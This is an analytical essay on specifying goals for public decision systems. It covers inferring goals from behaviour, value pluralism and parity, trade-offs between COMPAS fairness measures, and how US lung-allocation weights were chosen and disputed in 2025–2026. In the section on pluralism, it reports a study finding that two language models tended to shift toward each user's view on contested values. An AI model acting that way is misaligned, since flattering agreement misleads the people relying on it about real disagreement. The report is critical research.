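where *R* is the goal, π is the resulting rule for making decisions, and *p* is now a "planner", meaning whatever turns a goal into decisions, including any biases. An observer who knows π perfectly still has to split it into *p* and *R*. Any goal will do, because there is always some planner that would turn it into the observed decisions. In particular, if a planner and goal fit, so do the opposite goal and a planner that reverses everything. A doctor who always prescribes the right medicine could be trying to cure patients, or could be trying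 to harm them and getting it wrong every time. Watching the doctor in more situations doesn't help, since both accounts predict the same prescriptions everywhere.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing both the planner and the goal takes only a few extra symbols, so the opposite goal is about as simple as the real one. One of the simplest explanations is that the doctor's goal is to do whatever the doctor does. These results hold for any programming language in which a few basic operations are short. The researchers also argue, but don't prove, that the true explanation of human behaviour is much more complicated than these empty ones. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely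 to want and what counts as a reasonable mistake, and that no amount of observation can supply them.

The result is about people, whose planner nobody can read. For software, an engineer can often look at the code and see that it picks the option with the highest score, which rules out the reversed explanation. With access to the code and data, auditors can also see what each part of a goal contributes, as they did when they retrained the Allegheny tool without juvenile probation records. These checks are the strongest reason to ask for access instead of relying on decisions, however many there are.

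But a decision system includes the organisation around the software, and the people in it can be mistaken. Although PROGRESA's score was a known formula, the list can't show whether officials gave indigenous households less weight or misjudged how much they would gain. This is a small-scale version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, with beliefs in place of the planner. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) addresses beliefs directly, treating an agent's picture of how the world works as something we can only partly infer from its behaviour. In Mexico, a record of what officials expected when they designed the score would help. When the goal is clear, researchers can instead infer beliefs from behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe research that does this for professional tennis players' beliefs about their serves, since one can safely assume that the players want to win.

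Checking a system against a declared goal is easier than working out its goal from nothing, because decisions can count against a particular goal even when they can't identify the real one. If a hospital declares that patients in most danger go first, but its software keeps giving beds to people waiting for hip operations instead, either the declaration is false or the system is failing to achieve it. The hospital could say it made a mistake, which is plausible the first time but much less so if the errors all save money and continue after somebody has pointed them out.

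## Value pluralism and whether one objective can hold several values

A reviewer can check a goal against one norm at a time, but most public systems have to serve several values at once. New York's school match, for example, affects both how many pupils get the school they want and how much pupils from different backgrounds learn together. A system that maximises an objective function ranks every possible result by a single number, and some philosophers argue that no number can adequately represent several values. Whether they are right depends partly on which of four notions they have in mind.

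### Four notions that people run together

Reasonable disagreement exists between people who are informed and argue in good faith but still hold different values. In his later work, John Rawls treated such disagreement as the normal result of living in a free society rather than a sign that someone has made a mistake.

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values and none reduces to another. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that goods such as liberty and equality can all be real and still conflict. This conflict can occur even within one person. A city councillor, for example, can feel torn between letting parents choose their children's schools and keeping schools mixed.

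Values are incommensurable if no common scale measures them. Ruth Chang (2013) warns in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that the word covers "a jumble of loosely related ideas". Values can be incommensurable in the sense used here and still be ranked. The councillor may not know how many first choices a mixed school is worth, but still be sure that it is worth more than one first choice.

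Parity is Chang's own addition. Two options are on a par if they can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

| Notion | Example | Can one formula still rank the plans? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasonable disagreement | One councillor puts choice first, another puts mixing first | Yes for each councillor, but they need different formulas |
| Value pluralism | One councillor cares about both | Yes, if she can put the plans in order |
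| Incommensurability | She can't say how many first choices a mixed school is worth | Yes, if she can put the plans in order |
| Parity | She thinks that neither of two plans is better and that they aren't equal | No |

The middle rows matter because an objective function needs only an order. If the councillor can rank six plans, anyone can number them from 6 down to 1 and have software pick the plan with the highest number. Critics of single objectives therefore need cases where the ranking itself fails, since showing that values are plural or lack a common scale is not enough.

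### The small-improvement argument

*The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) uses a choice of drinks to argue that two options may not be equally good even when neither is better. Suppose a cup of coffee tastes neither better nor worse to you than a cup of jasmine tea, and a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea. If the coffee and the first tea were equally good, the more fragrant tea would also taste better than the coffee. But you may well find that it doesn't, in which case the coffee and the first tea are not equally good.

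The same can happen with plans for a city's schools. Here are three plans for 100 pupils:

| Plan | Pupils who get their first choice | Pupils in mixed schools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 | 30 |
| A+ | 81 | 30 |
| B | 60 | 70 |

The councillor thinks neither A nor B is better. A+ is clearly better than A, since one more pupil gets their first choice and nobody loses. Yet that hardly seems enough to make A+ better than B. If all three judgements are correct, A is not better than B, worse than B or equal to B.

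A sceptic can reply that one plan is better and the councillor just doesn't know which. Chang chose drinks to block this reply, because you know how both taste and nobody is a better judge of which you like more. For harder comparisons, she imagines a committee that studies two philosophers' published work. After long study, its members may have positive evidence that neither philosopher is more talented, and the sceptic would have to explain why careful people so often get this wrong. The sceptic's reply is still much stronger for school plans than for tea. A council rarely knows how a plan will affect pupils' exam results or friendships, so better evidence could show that one of two apparently unrankable plans is better.

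Other philosophers attribute the hard cases to vague language. "Bald" has borderline cases that counting hairs wouldn't settle. "Better" may be vague in the same way, so that it is neither true nor false that plan A is better than plan B. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Andersson and Hsieh (2025) report that the most influential argument for this view, by John Broome, relies on a principle with many proposed counterexamples. The view is still attractive because everybody already accepts that some words are vague, so it can explain the hard cases without adding a new relation between values.

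If none of the three usual relations holds between two options, they might be impossible to compare. Chang argues that some such options are comparable. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with somebody plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, and Chang thinks that one small step can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. *Parity and Comparability* (2016) objects that this principle may assume what Chang set out to prove. The dispute changes little for a designer, because a formula fails to match the councillor's judgements either way. It matters more to the council, since Chang holds that nobody can justify a choice between options that can't be compared.

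### The argument against a single objective

The argument from pluralism runs as follows:

1. An objective function ranks every pair of options.
2. Some conflicts of value admit no such ranking.
3. So no objective function captures the values at stake.

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) makes this kind of argument against building AI around any fixed statement of human values. In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) bases a similar argument on parity.

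The claim about objective functions is a fact about numbers, since any score is higher than, lower than or equal to any other. To match the councillor's view that neither A nor B is better, a formula must give them the same score. It must give A+ more than A, and so more than B. But she denies that A+ is better than B. No formula can agree with all three of her judgements, however complicated it is. (A function that reports first choices and mixing as two separate numbers escapes the problem, but then the software has no single highest score to pick.)

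It is harder to show that the options in some conflicts can't be ranked. Spizzirri takes Berlin to have shown that there are no correct weights to find, but pluralism alone doesn't entail this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes. The argument therefore depends on examples such as the tea and the school plans, and on the replies to the objection that these show only ignorance or vagueness. Even if those replies fail, a designer still couldn't defend one exact number as the right weight. If the councillor is merely ignorant, a correct weight exists but she can't tell what it is. If "better" is vague, several weights are equally acceptable.

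The conclusion is true or false depending on what "captures" means. Suppose the city scores each plan by

first choices + 0.5 × pupils in mixed schools.

A and B then score 95 each and A+ scores 96. The formula therefore ranks A+ above B, which misdescribes the councillor's values, because she thinks neither plan is better than the other. For the same reason, she would not call choosing A+ a mistake. As long as both weights are positive, the formula will never pick a plan if another does better on one measure and at least as well on the other. On one view of rational choice, which the Stanford entry links to the economist Amartya Sen, a choice is justified as long as no alternative is better. So the argument refutes the claim that a formula expresses all that people value, but it doesn't rule out a city using the formula as a tool. Spizzirri accepts something close to this, allowing that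 a fixed specification is often adequate for a tool that has a limited task and that people monitor from outside.

### Constraints, ranges of weights and decisions

A designer who accepts the argument can avoid committing to one exact weight. The city could require that at least 40 of the 100 pupils go to mixed schools and then maximise first choices, without saying what mixing is worth. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, also describe duty-based ethics as a set of constraints on what anyone may do, and note that its defenders struggle to justify the particular constraints they choose. City officials would still have to weigh mixing against first choices when setting the limit, because to defend 40 over 50 they must explain why the extra mixing isn't worth the first choices that would be lost.

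Another option is to keep a range of weights. Suppose the councillor accepts any weight on mixing from 0.4 to 0.6, and calls one plan better than another only if it scores higher at every weight in the range. A+ then beats A, while B neither beats nor loses to either of them, which matches all her judgements. Giving each plan a range of scores and comparing those ranges would not work, because A scores between 92 and 98 and A+ between 93 and 99, and the overlap would hide that A+ is better. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that ranges of value can't represent parity in general. With a range of weights, the software can discard every plan that some other plan beats and leave people to choose among the rest.

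Spizzirri objects that this only postpones the problem. The city can open its schools under only one plan. To choose that plan, somebody must apply an implicit weighting, pick arbitrarily or ask people to judge each case. Asking people is impractical for a system that makes thousands of decisions.

The objection is right that a choice settles the conflict for the pupils concerned. It is less clear that every reasoned choice amounts to a weighting. There could also be a plan C with 68 first choices and 45 pupils in mixed schools, and no other plan beats it on both measures. C outscores A only if the weight on mixing is above 0.8, and outscores B only if the weight is below 0.32, so no weight would select C. But a councillor who wanted at least 65 first choices and at least 40 pupils in mixed schools would still choose it.

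Making each choice separately carries a different danger, because steps that each look permissible can leave the city with a worse plan than the one it started with. The city could replace A with a version of B that has one pupil fewer in a mixed school, because neither plan is better, and later replace that plan with a version of A that has only 79 first choices, for the same reason. Broome's remedy is to treat the earlier choice as settled unless the person who made it openly disowns it.

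This is a good reason to regard weights as decisions rather than discoveries. In Chang's view, people who face options on a par can create a new reason by committing themselves to one of them. A council that adopts a weight of 0.5, whether from a survey, a vote or an expert panel, need not claim to have measured anything, but it does have to record the decision and stick to it until it openly revises it. Chang's examples, however, mostly concern people choosing for themselves. Unlike someone who commits to a career in law, a council imposes its choice on others, including families who would have chosen a different weight.

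### The case for one explicit measure

Consequentialists judge actions by their outcomes alone, and many would say that all this makes too much of the difficulty. In Card and Smith's formulation, the best action is the one that maximises the expected value of *v*(*c*), where *c* stands for all the consequences of the action and *v* says how good they are. Defenders of a single measure can argue like this:

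1. Officials who must choose between plans will give up some of one value to get more of another.
2. Refusing to state the rate of exchange doesn't prevent the sacrifice.
3. Unstated rates are likely to be inconsistent, and the public can't easily challenge them.
4. So officials should state their trade-offs in one measure.

The point about inconsistency is stronger than it looks. Suppose that officials in the east of a city give up three first choices for each extra pupil in a mixed school, while officials in the west give up one. If the east mixed one pupil fewer and the west one more, the city would have as much mixing as before and two more pupils with their first choice. This works even if the two values are incommensurable, because it depends only on the rates being different and not on either being correct. Somebody who cares about both values therefore has a reason to want one rate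 across the city, unless the districts differ in a way that justifies two. (Pupils in the east may have had segregated schools for decades.)

The argument is weaker on the need for one measure. A city can be explicit by publishing how each plan performs on first choices and on mixing, and parents learn more from those results than from a total. Plans A and B both score 95, and a parent who saw only the score couldn't tell which value the city had sacrificed.

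Card and Smith make a weaker claim than this argument. They accept that there is "no universally acceptable evaluation function", and that advocating one is a political act. They add that reasonable people may also differ on how likely each outcome is and how much the distant future counts. The usual way to define *v* is to add up everyone's welfare, which treats an equal society and a very unequal one alike if their totals match. The consequentialist case is still valuable in this weaker form, because it requires officials to look at all the effects of a decision and to be consistent about them, whatever weights they choose.

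### COMPAS and the conflict between fairness measures

Conflicts also arise within what looks like a single value. COMPAS is commercial software from a company then called Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida mainly used it to help decide whom to release before trial. In 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, an investigation by the American news organisation, compared the scores with new arrests over the following two years, counting any score above 4 as higher risk:

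| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate: share of all defendants arrested again | 51% | 39% |
| Precision: share of those rated higher risk who were arrested again | 63% | 59% |
| False-positive rate: share of those not arrested again whom the software rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate: share of those arrested again whom the software rated low risk | 28% | 48% |

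ProPublica concluded that the errors were biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk rating meant much the same for both groups, since precision was similar. Both sides' percentages were correct, but ProPublica answered that Northpointe's argument reflected the view of the judges who used the scores, and that the scores looked very different to defendants wrongly rated as future criminals.

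Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how this could be. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, and software with precision *q* and miss rate *m*. Of the *pN* people who reoffend, the software flags (1 − *m*)*pN*. Since a share *q* of all flags are correct, there are (1 − *q*)/*q* wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who don't reoffend gives

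false-positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)/*q* × (1 − *m*).

Suppose the software has a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.3 in two groups. For both groups, the product of the last two factors is 0.4/0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.467. If half of one group reoffends, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1 and the false-positive rate is about 47%. If 30% of the other group reoffends, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 3/7 and the rate is 20%. The software therefore wrongly flags people who do not reoffend more than twice as often in the first group, even though its precision and miss rate are the same in both.

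The formula also helps explain the COMPAS figures. If the software had been as precise for white defendants as for Black defendants, with the same miss rate, it would still have wrongly flagged about 27% of white defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 45% of Black defendants who did not. The different base rates alone would therefore have produced most of the gap.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that state a probability. They considered three conditions:

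- Calibration: among people in each group with a score of, say, 0.7, about 70% reoffend.
- Balance for people who reoffend: their average score is the same in both groups.
- Balance for people who don't reoffend: their average score is also the same in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the software predicts perfectly. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let *y* be the average score of people who reoffend and *x* the average score of those who don't. Calibration makes the average score in each group equal to its base rate, so *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, which rearranges to

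*x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*).

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the equation holds for both only when *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which means the software must give every reoffender a score of 1 and everyone else 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conditions can't all hold even approximately unless the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. Their result applies to judges' estimates of risk as well as to software.

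A designer can still equalise any one of these measures by accepting worse results elsewhere. In the worked example, the software could cut the first group's false-positive rate from 47% to 20% at the same precision, but it would then miss 70% of that group's reoffenders instead of 30%. It could also equalise the rates, without helping anyone, by wrongly flagging another 187 of every 1,000 people in the second group.

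The base rates are also open to challenge. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a data-processing error had raised the overall reoffending rate in ProPublica's data from 36.2% to 45.1%, though it had little effect on the false-positive and miss rates. A deeper problem is that the target variable measures arrests rather than crimes. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the recorded gap in base rates exaggerates the gap in behaviour, and software that predicts arrests with equal precision across racial groups does not predict crimes with equal precision.

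Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem rules out satisfying every competing measure of fairness at once, but it leaves open that one of them is better for a given purpose. A false positive does serious harm if a high score leads to detention, while a false negative may be worse if the score leads to an offer of help. Chouldechova draws this distinction and confines the analysis of harm to penalties. The theorem doesn't by itself support Goodman's inference that the measures are on a par, so that only people, by committing to one, can settle what a fair system is. To establish parity, Goodman would need cases where informed people judge neither measure better for the purpose, and where a slight improvement on one measure doesn't change their minds.

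Card and Smith would not accept either side's measure as the final aim, because such measures count only the people a system scores and only the immediate result. Detaining a defendant also affects his children, his employer and anyone he might have harmed. A consequentialist would include all these effects in *v*, along with the relative seriousness of the two kinds of error. Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative is anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15 times as serious as a false positive. Officials relying on different estimates could defend very different thresholds.

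### Outputs or authority

Researchers who try to build pluralism into AI systems disagree about where it belongs. Some look for it in a system's outputs, and count a language model as pluralistic if its answers cover the range of reasonable views, if users can steer it towards a particular outlook, or if its answers match the spread of opinion in a population.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, think this is not enough, because a model can represent every view across its users while agreeing with each of them separately. In a small test on contested values, they found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken, tended to shift towards the user's view and did poorly at revising their positions for good reasons. An official who discussed a hard case with such a model could easily conclude that there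 was nothing to dispute. Vishwarupe and colleagues want models to point out value conflicts and to change position only in response to reasons. They admit that people may disagree about which reasons count as principled.

*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) distinguishes pluralism of outcomes, which concerns a system's outputs, from procedural pluralism, which concerns who has authority over its categories, evidence and rules for combining judgements. One case is a project to train image software to design inclusive public spaces. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which were reduced in workshops to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. Participants then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images. The developers used majority voting to choose one preferred image in each pair, and trained the software on these preferences. People preferred the trained model's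 images more often than the original model's, but often gave a neutral answer.

A neutral answer could mean that two images were equally good, that the person couldn't tell from a picture, or that the images were on a par. The developers could have tested for parity by slightly improving one image and asking again. Forcing people to state a preference removes that information. Mushkani suggests reporting neutral answers and keeping the criteria separate, and wants the people affected to be able to contest the criteria.

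Mushkani's evidence is limited to three urban projects on which Mushkani also worked, and nobody has yet shown that the proposed audit improves decisions. Institutions must still choose and act under procedural pluralism. Mushkani accepts this, and asks them to give public reasons, record dissent and leave a way to revise the decision. Spizzirri reaches a similar view from the argument about weights, objecting less to specifying values than to a specification that nobody can revise.

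The distinction is useful for systems such as COMPAS, where debate has focused mostly on outputs. Even if a county let each judge choose between equal precision and equal error rates, defendants would still have no way to contest the use of arrests to measure reoffending.

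## Turning competing values into weights: the allocation of donor organs

When a deceased donor's lungs become available in the United States, software uses a published formula to rank the patients who could receive them. The committee that designed the formula had to decide how much a patient's urgency should count relative to other factors, such as how far the lungs must be flown. The committee documented how it chose the weights, and there is also a record of the dispute that began when the board above it changed them in 2025.

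### From classes to a score

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the national rules. Until 2023 it sorted lung candidates into classes, and everyone in one class came before anyone in the next. Each list had 36 classes, according to *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021), a briefing for the network's board. A candidate 249 nautical miles from the donor hospital with the same blood type as the donor would therefore come ahead of a much sicker candidate at 251 nautical miles with a compatible but different blood type.

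The new system gives each candidate a score out of 100, which combines five goals:

- urgency, measured by how long the candidate can expect to live in the next year without a transplant
- survival, measured by how long the candidate can expect to live in the five years after one
- biological difficulty, for candidates whose blood type, antibodies or height rule out many donors
- access, for candidates who are under 18 or who once donated an organ themselves
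- efficient placement, which favours candidates near the donor hospital.

The candidate gets a rating from 0 to 100 on each attribute, and the score is

*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₉*r*₉,

where *r* is the rating, *w* is the weight and the nine weights add up to 100%. With a weight of 25% on urgency, an urgency rating of 75.6 is worth 18.9 points.

The ratings contain value judgements too. The urgency curve is steepest for the sickest candidates, because a lost day uses up a quarter of the remaining time for somebody who can wait four days, but only 1% for somebody who can wait a hundred. The survival scale is a straight line, on the view that each extra day of life after a transplant is worth the same.

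### The analytic hierarchy process

To get a first set of weights, the network used the analytic hierarchy process, a method developed by the mathematician Thomas Saaty. People compare goals two at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important).

Suppose a nurse says that urgency is twice as important as survival, survival is three times as important as efficiency, and urgency is four times as important as efficiency. Her answers fill a table, with the reverse of each comparison as a fraction:

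| | Urgency | Survival | Efficiency | Cube root of the row's product | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 56% |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 32% |
| Efficiency | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.44 | 12% |

To get each weight, multiply the three numbers in the row, take the cube root and divide by the total of the three cube roots, which is 3.58. (With more than three goals, Saaty's method needs slightly heavier algebra.)

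The nurse's answers don't quite fit together. Two times three is six, but she said four. The consistency check measures how serious this is. Let *d* be the cube root of 6/4, or about 1.145. Then

λ = 1 + *d* + 1/*d* = 3.018,

which would be exactly 3 if her answers agreed perfectly. The inconsistency index is (λ − 3)/2, or 0.009. Dividing this by 0.58, roughly the average index for answers given at random, gives 0.016. The usual convention is to accept anything below 0.1, so she passes.

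Now suppose she had called efficiency twice as important as urgency. Her preferences would be circular, and the ratio would be 0.63. The arithmetic would still produce weights of 33%, 38% and 29%, as if she found the three goals about equally important. So the check is worth looking at before the weights. Passing it proves little, though, since a person can be perfectly consistent and hold indefensible views.

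A harder problem is deciding what "twice as important" means. Whether urgency matters more than distance depends on how large the differences in urgency and distance are. A ten-mile difference hardly matters, but a 4,000-mile difference may rule out the transplant.

### The 2020 exercise and the old rules

In the summer of 2020 the network invited patients, professionals and the public to compare six considerations in this way. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) reports that 196 people responded and took eight minutes on average. About 44% worked in transplant hospitals and 31% were in the patient group, which included relatives and donors. The sample was lopsided. Many of the patients were from the Washington area because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part, according to the minutes of the meeting that received the results (OPTN, 2020). Two-thirds of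 the patient group were transplant recipients or their relatives, and only 17% were still waiting for a transplant or related to someone who was. People who already have new lungs may well care more about survival after a transplant than people who don't.

The network also hired analysts to work out the weights implied by the old rules, with a method like the one economists applied to Mexico's poverty programme. The table compares the results with the weights the network later adopted:

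| Consideration | Old rules, inferred | 2020 exercise | Score from 2023 | Score since May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urgency | 7% | 18% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 19% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Biological difficulty | 5% | 18% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Age | 4% | 22% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Earlier living donation | None | 11% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Efficient placement | 81% | 10% | 10% | 15% |

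In UNOS's *Building a new, more flexible system for organ allocation*, an interview with staff of the organisation that ran the network, Alcorn recalls that many people "were shocked" by the 81% weight on proximity. That figure comes from comparing a candidate at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. Over more realistic distances, proximity still counted for more than any other factor, but for far less than 81%. The size of a weight also doesn't show which patients it favours. The old rules for lungs from adult donors put adults ahead of children, so the 4% for age counted against children, the patients whom the 2020 participants most wanted to help.

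The groups disagreed about several considerations. Staff of organ procurement organisations, which recover organs and offer them to hospitals, ranked priority for people who had previously been living donors first, while every other group ranked it last or second to last. Only transplant hospital staff ranked urgency first. When participants divided 100% between urgency and survival, the general public gave urgency 36% and hospital staff gave it 56%. The committee's members had given it about 75%.

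Whoever combines such answers has to decide how much each person's answer counts. The figures in the table weight six groups equally, so the tissue-matching laboratory staff, who were 4% of participants (about eight people), had as much influence as the 57 people in the patient group. Each laboratory worker therefore counted about seven times as much as each patient. Counting every participant equally would instead have favoured hospital staff, who were the most numerous. Neither rule is neutral, and the choice between them has to be made by people rather than by the software.

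The written comments helped change the score by raising points that the 1-to-9 ratings could not express. The exercise asked about survival in the first year after transplant. Several people objected that a year was too short, which was part of the reason the committee later switched to five years. Another participant rejected the comparison between urgency and survival altogether, arguing that what matters is how much longer a patient would live with a transplant than without one.

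### Choosing by consequences

The committee did not simply adopt the participants' weights. It used them to pick policies to simulate, and then looked at the predicted results. Valapour, Lehr and colleagues (2022), in *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system*, describe the second round, which replayed two years of real candidates and donors under six sets of weights:

| Weight on efficiency | Deaths on the waiting list, urgency and survival equal | Deaths on the waiting list, urgency double | Median distance, equal weights |
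| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 260 | 231 | 353 nautical miles |
| 15% | 269 | 236 | 283 |
| 20% | 280 | 247 | 236 |
| Old rules | 435 | | 195 |

All six did much better than the old rules. The committee gave urgency and survival equal weight and efficiency 10%, although doubling the weight on urgency was predicted to result in 29 fewer deaths on the waiting list. The choice is defensible if equal weighting adds enough years of life after transplant. But the simulation covered only two years after transplant, so it could not measure most of the benefit that a five-year measure is meant to bring. The committee therefore relied on a value judgement that was closer to the participants' view than to its members' own first answers.

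Early results since the score took effect in March 2023 are mostly good. Krynychka and Hartwig (2026), in *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, review studies which found that more patients got transplants and fewer died waiting, with no loss of short-term survival. Access seems to have improved for women, short candidates and some of those with many antibodies. Lungs now travel further, however, and patients with blood type O are still at a disadvantage. (Hartwig chaired the network's lung committee in 2025, so this isn't an outsider's verdict.)

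Valapour and colleagues predicted that the transplant rate for candidates with blood type O would rise from 1.54 per patient-year to at least 1.84. Neeraj Sinha, in a comment collected on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, says that the rate fell instead, because the simulation had underestimated the effect of removing the old priority for identical blood types. The network changed the blood type points in September 2023, after which the rate improved. Simulation helps a committee by letting it choose between outcomes instead of abstract percentages, but only to the extent that the model is accurate.

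### The vote of 20 November 2025

A ranked list protects patients only if the people who place organs follow it. Procurement organisations sometimes skip candidates, for example to place an organ quickly when the list is long. In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, reported that skipping had increased since the lung score took effect. The board asked the lung committee for a proposal by 20 November.

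The government's case, as its officials put it to the committee, runs roughly as follows:

1. Skipping deprives patients of offers that the rules entitle them to. About 15% of lungs went out of sequence in 2024.
2. Compliance fell most in the Northeast and Midwest, where the new score had changed allocation most, and not in the West, where it had changed little.
3. More weight on distance would bring fewer hospitals to the top of each list, which would make the list easier to work through.
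4. So more weight on distance should reduce skipping.

Officials added that the network faced legal liability over skipped patients, that allocation should be orderly rather than arbitrary, and that the network could review the change after about two months.

Simulations give the third step some support. With a 15% weight and a steeper penalty for long distances, the median number of hospitals among the first 25 places on the list fell from 16 to 14, and lungs travelled about 100 nautical miles less. The evidence that these changes would reduce skipping is weak. In the minutes of the committee's meeting on 17 November (OPTN, 2025), a member explained that lists take so long because hospitals have an hour to answer the first offers and then half an hour for each further candidate, even when several candidates are at the same hospital. Twenty candidates can therefore take eleven hours wherever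 they live. Members also pointed out that skipping had already declined over the previous two months without any change to the score, and nobody could tell them whether being skipped raised a patient's risk of dying.

Twelve members voted for no change while the network monitored the trend, and no one voted for any of the three alternatives. The vice chair then asked which alternative they would choose if the board insisted on one. Nine picked the 15% weight with the steeper penalty, and three abstained. Three days later, the board imposed the 15% weight by 30 votes to 2. According to the record of that meeting (OPTN, 2025), board members discussed whether the decline in skipping would last once people felt less closely watched. The board used an emergency procedure that allowed public comment after the change. The new weight expires twelve months after taking effect unless the board adopts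 it permanently.

Five points out of 100 sounds like a small adjustment. But the other weights shrank in proportion, so efficiency went from 40% of the weight on urgency to 64%. To see what that can do, take two candidates who differ only in urgency and distance, and leave the distance ratings themselves unchanged:

| | Urgency rating | Efficiency rating | Points at the old weights | Points at the new weights |
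| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sicker and further away | 70 | 30 | 20.5 | 21.0 |
| Less sick and nearer | 50 | 75 | 20.0 | 23.1 |

The sicker patient comes first at the old weights and second at the new ones.

In February 2026 the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient group, wrote to the network and HRSA with the support of 17 other organisations. It objected that patients had had no say, that the board had overridden its own experts, that the skipping problem had largely resolved itself, and that the change would lead to more deaths among the patients who are hardest to match. The evidence doesn't establish that more patients would die, or that the change is safe. The simulations showed a slight rise in deaths on the waiting list, within the margin of error, and slightly fewer transplants for children and very short candidates. An analyst warned the committee that deaths on the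 list are too rare for a short trial to detect a difference, so the government's two-month review could detect an improvement in compliance but probably not an increase in deaths.

Every other part of the score lost the same proportion, and urgency and survival lost more points than biological factors such as height and blood type. Yet the foundation also describes the points as coming from the biological factors. A proportional cut is still a choice, though it looks neutral. Sinha wants the old weights back, but suggests taking all five points from the priority for children if the 15% stays.

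The complaint about procedure is stronger. The board declared an emergency in November, but the new weights took effect only in May 2026. At the same November meeting, it was preparing a 30-day expedited comment period for a different policy, so it could probably have heard from patients about the lung score before the change took effect. The claim that the board ignored its experts needs some qualification, because according to OPTN (2025), the minutes of an earlier meeting, the committee had itself suggested a short trial of more points for efficiency, and the board chose the committee's fallback over the other alternatives. Perhaps the fairest criticism came from LifeLink of Georgia, an organ procurement organisation, which accepts that the board has the final say but wants it to explain why it departed from the committee's advice.

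The public could comment from May until early July 2026. The comments OPTN published include many from patients and transplant doctors who want the old weights restored. The network says in its proposal that the change "will not completely alleviate" skipping. In June a board member was still asking for figures on skipping by type of organ, which she said would help to evaluate the lung decision (OPTN, 2026). The agenda for the board's 20 August meeting includes no vote on the lung score (OPTN, 2026). If the board does not act, the emergency weights lapse in May 2027.

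### Kidneys and the search for weights

The network began the same reform for kidneys by asking people about their values, then increasingly looked for weights that would produce the outcomes it wanted. Temple (2025), in *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025*, explains that the kidney committee ran a public exercise in 2021 and used it to set initial weights on ten attributes. The committee then wrote down what it wanted each attribute to achieve, such as equal access for patients with different levels of antibodies. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) searched for combinations of weights that would come close to meeting all these objectives at once. Pivo and colleagues described work of this kind in *Transplantation Direct* in 2025, simulating thousands of possible kidney policies. A committee can use the results to see how much of one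 outcome it must give up to get more of another.

Weimer (2025) observes in *Evidence and Values in Continuous Distribution Design* that weights became "design features" in an optimisation exercise more than statements of values. There is a good case for treating weights this way, because hardly anyone has a considered opinion on whether distance should count for 10% or 15%, but many people could say whether 70 fewer miles of travel are worth nine more deaths, which is roughly the choice in the lung simulations.

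The list of objectives still contains value judgements, however. Several of the kidney committee's objectives are to keep a group's priority "similar to current policy", and an optimiser that meets them will reproduce whatever was unfair in the old rules. The list can also be incomplete. In September 2023, after two years of work towards a score meant mainly to cause little disruption, the board told the committee to add three aims, including wasting fewer kidneys. The analysts then had to build new models of which kidneys hospitals would refuse. None of those models could reliably simulate how long a kidney spends on ice, although hospitals become less likely to accept a kidney as that time increases.

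The reform has since stalled. When the board voted on lungs in November 2025, it also discussed what the vote meant for "unpausing" work on other organs. The board's August 2026 agenda does not include the kidney score.

### Arrow's theorem and averaged ratings

All these exercises combine many people's judgements by a rule, which is called aggregation. The best-known result about it concerns rankings. Suppose three people rank urgency, survival and efficiency:

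| | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Urgency | Survival | Efficiency |
| Ben | Survival | Efficiency | Urgency |
| Cara | Efficiency | Urgency | Survival |

Two of the three people put urgency above survival, two put survival above efficiency, and two put efficiency above urgency. Majority voting therefore gives the group a circular ranking, although each person's own ranking is consistent.

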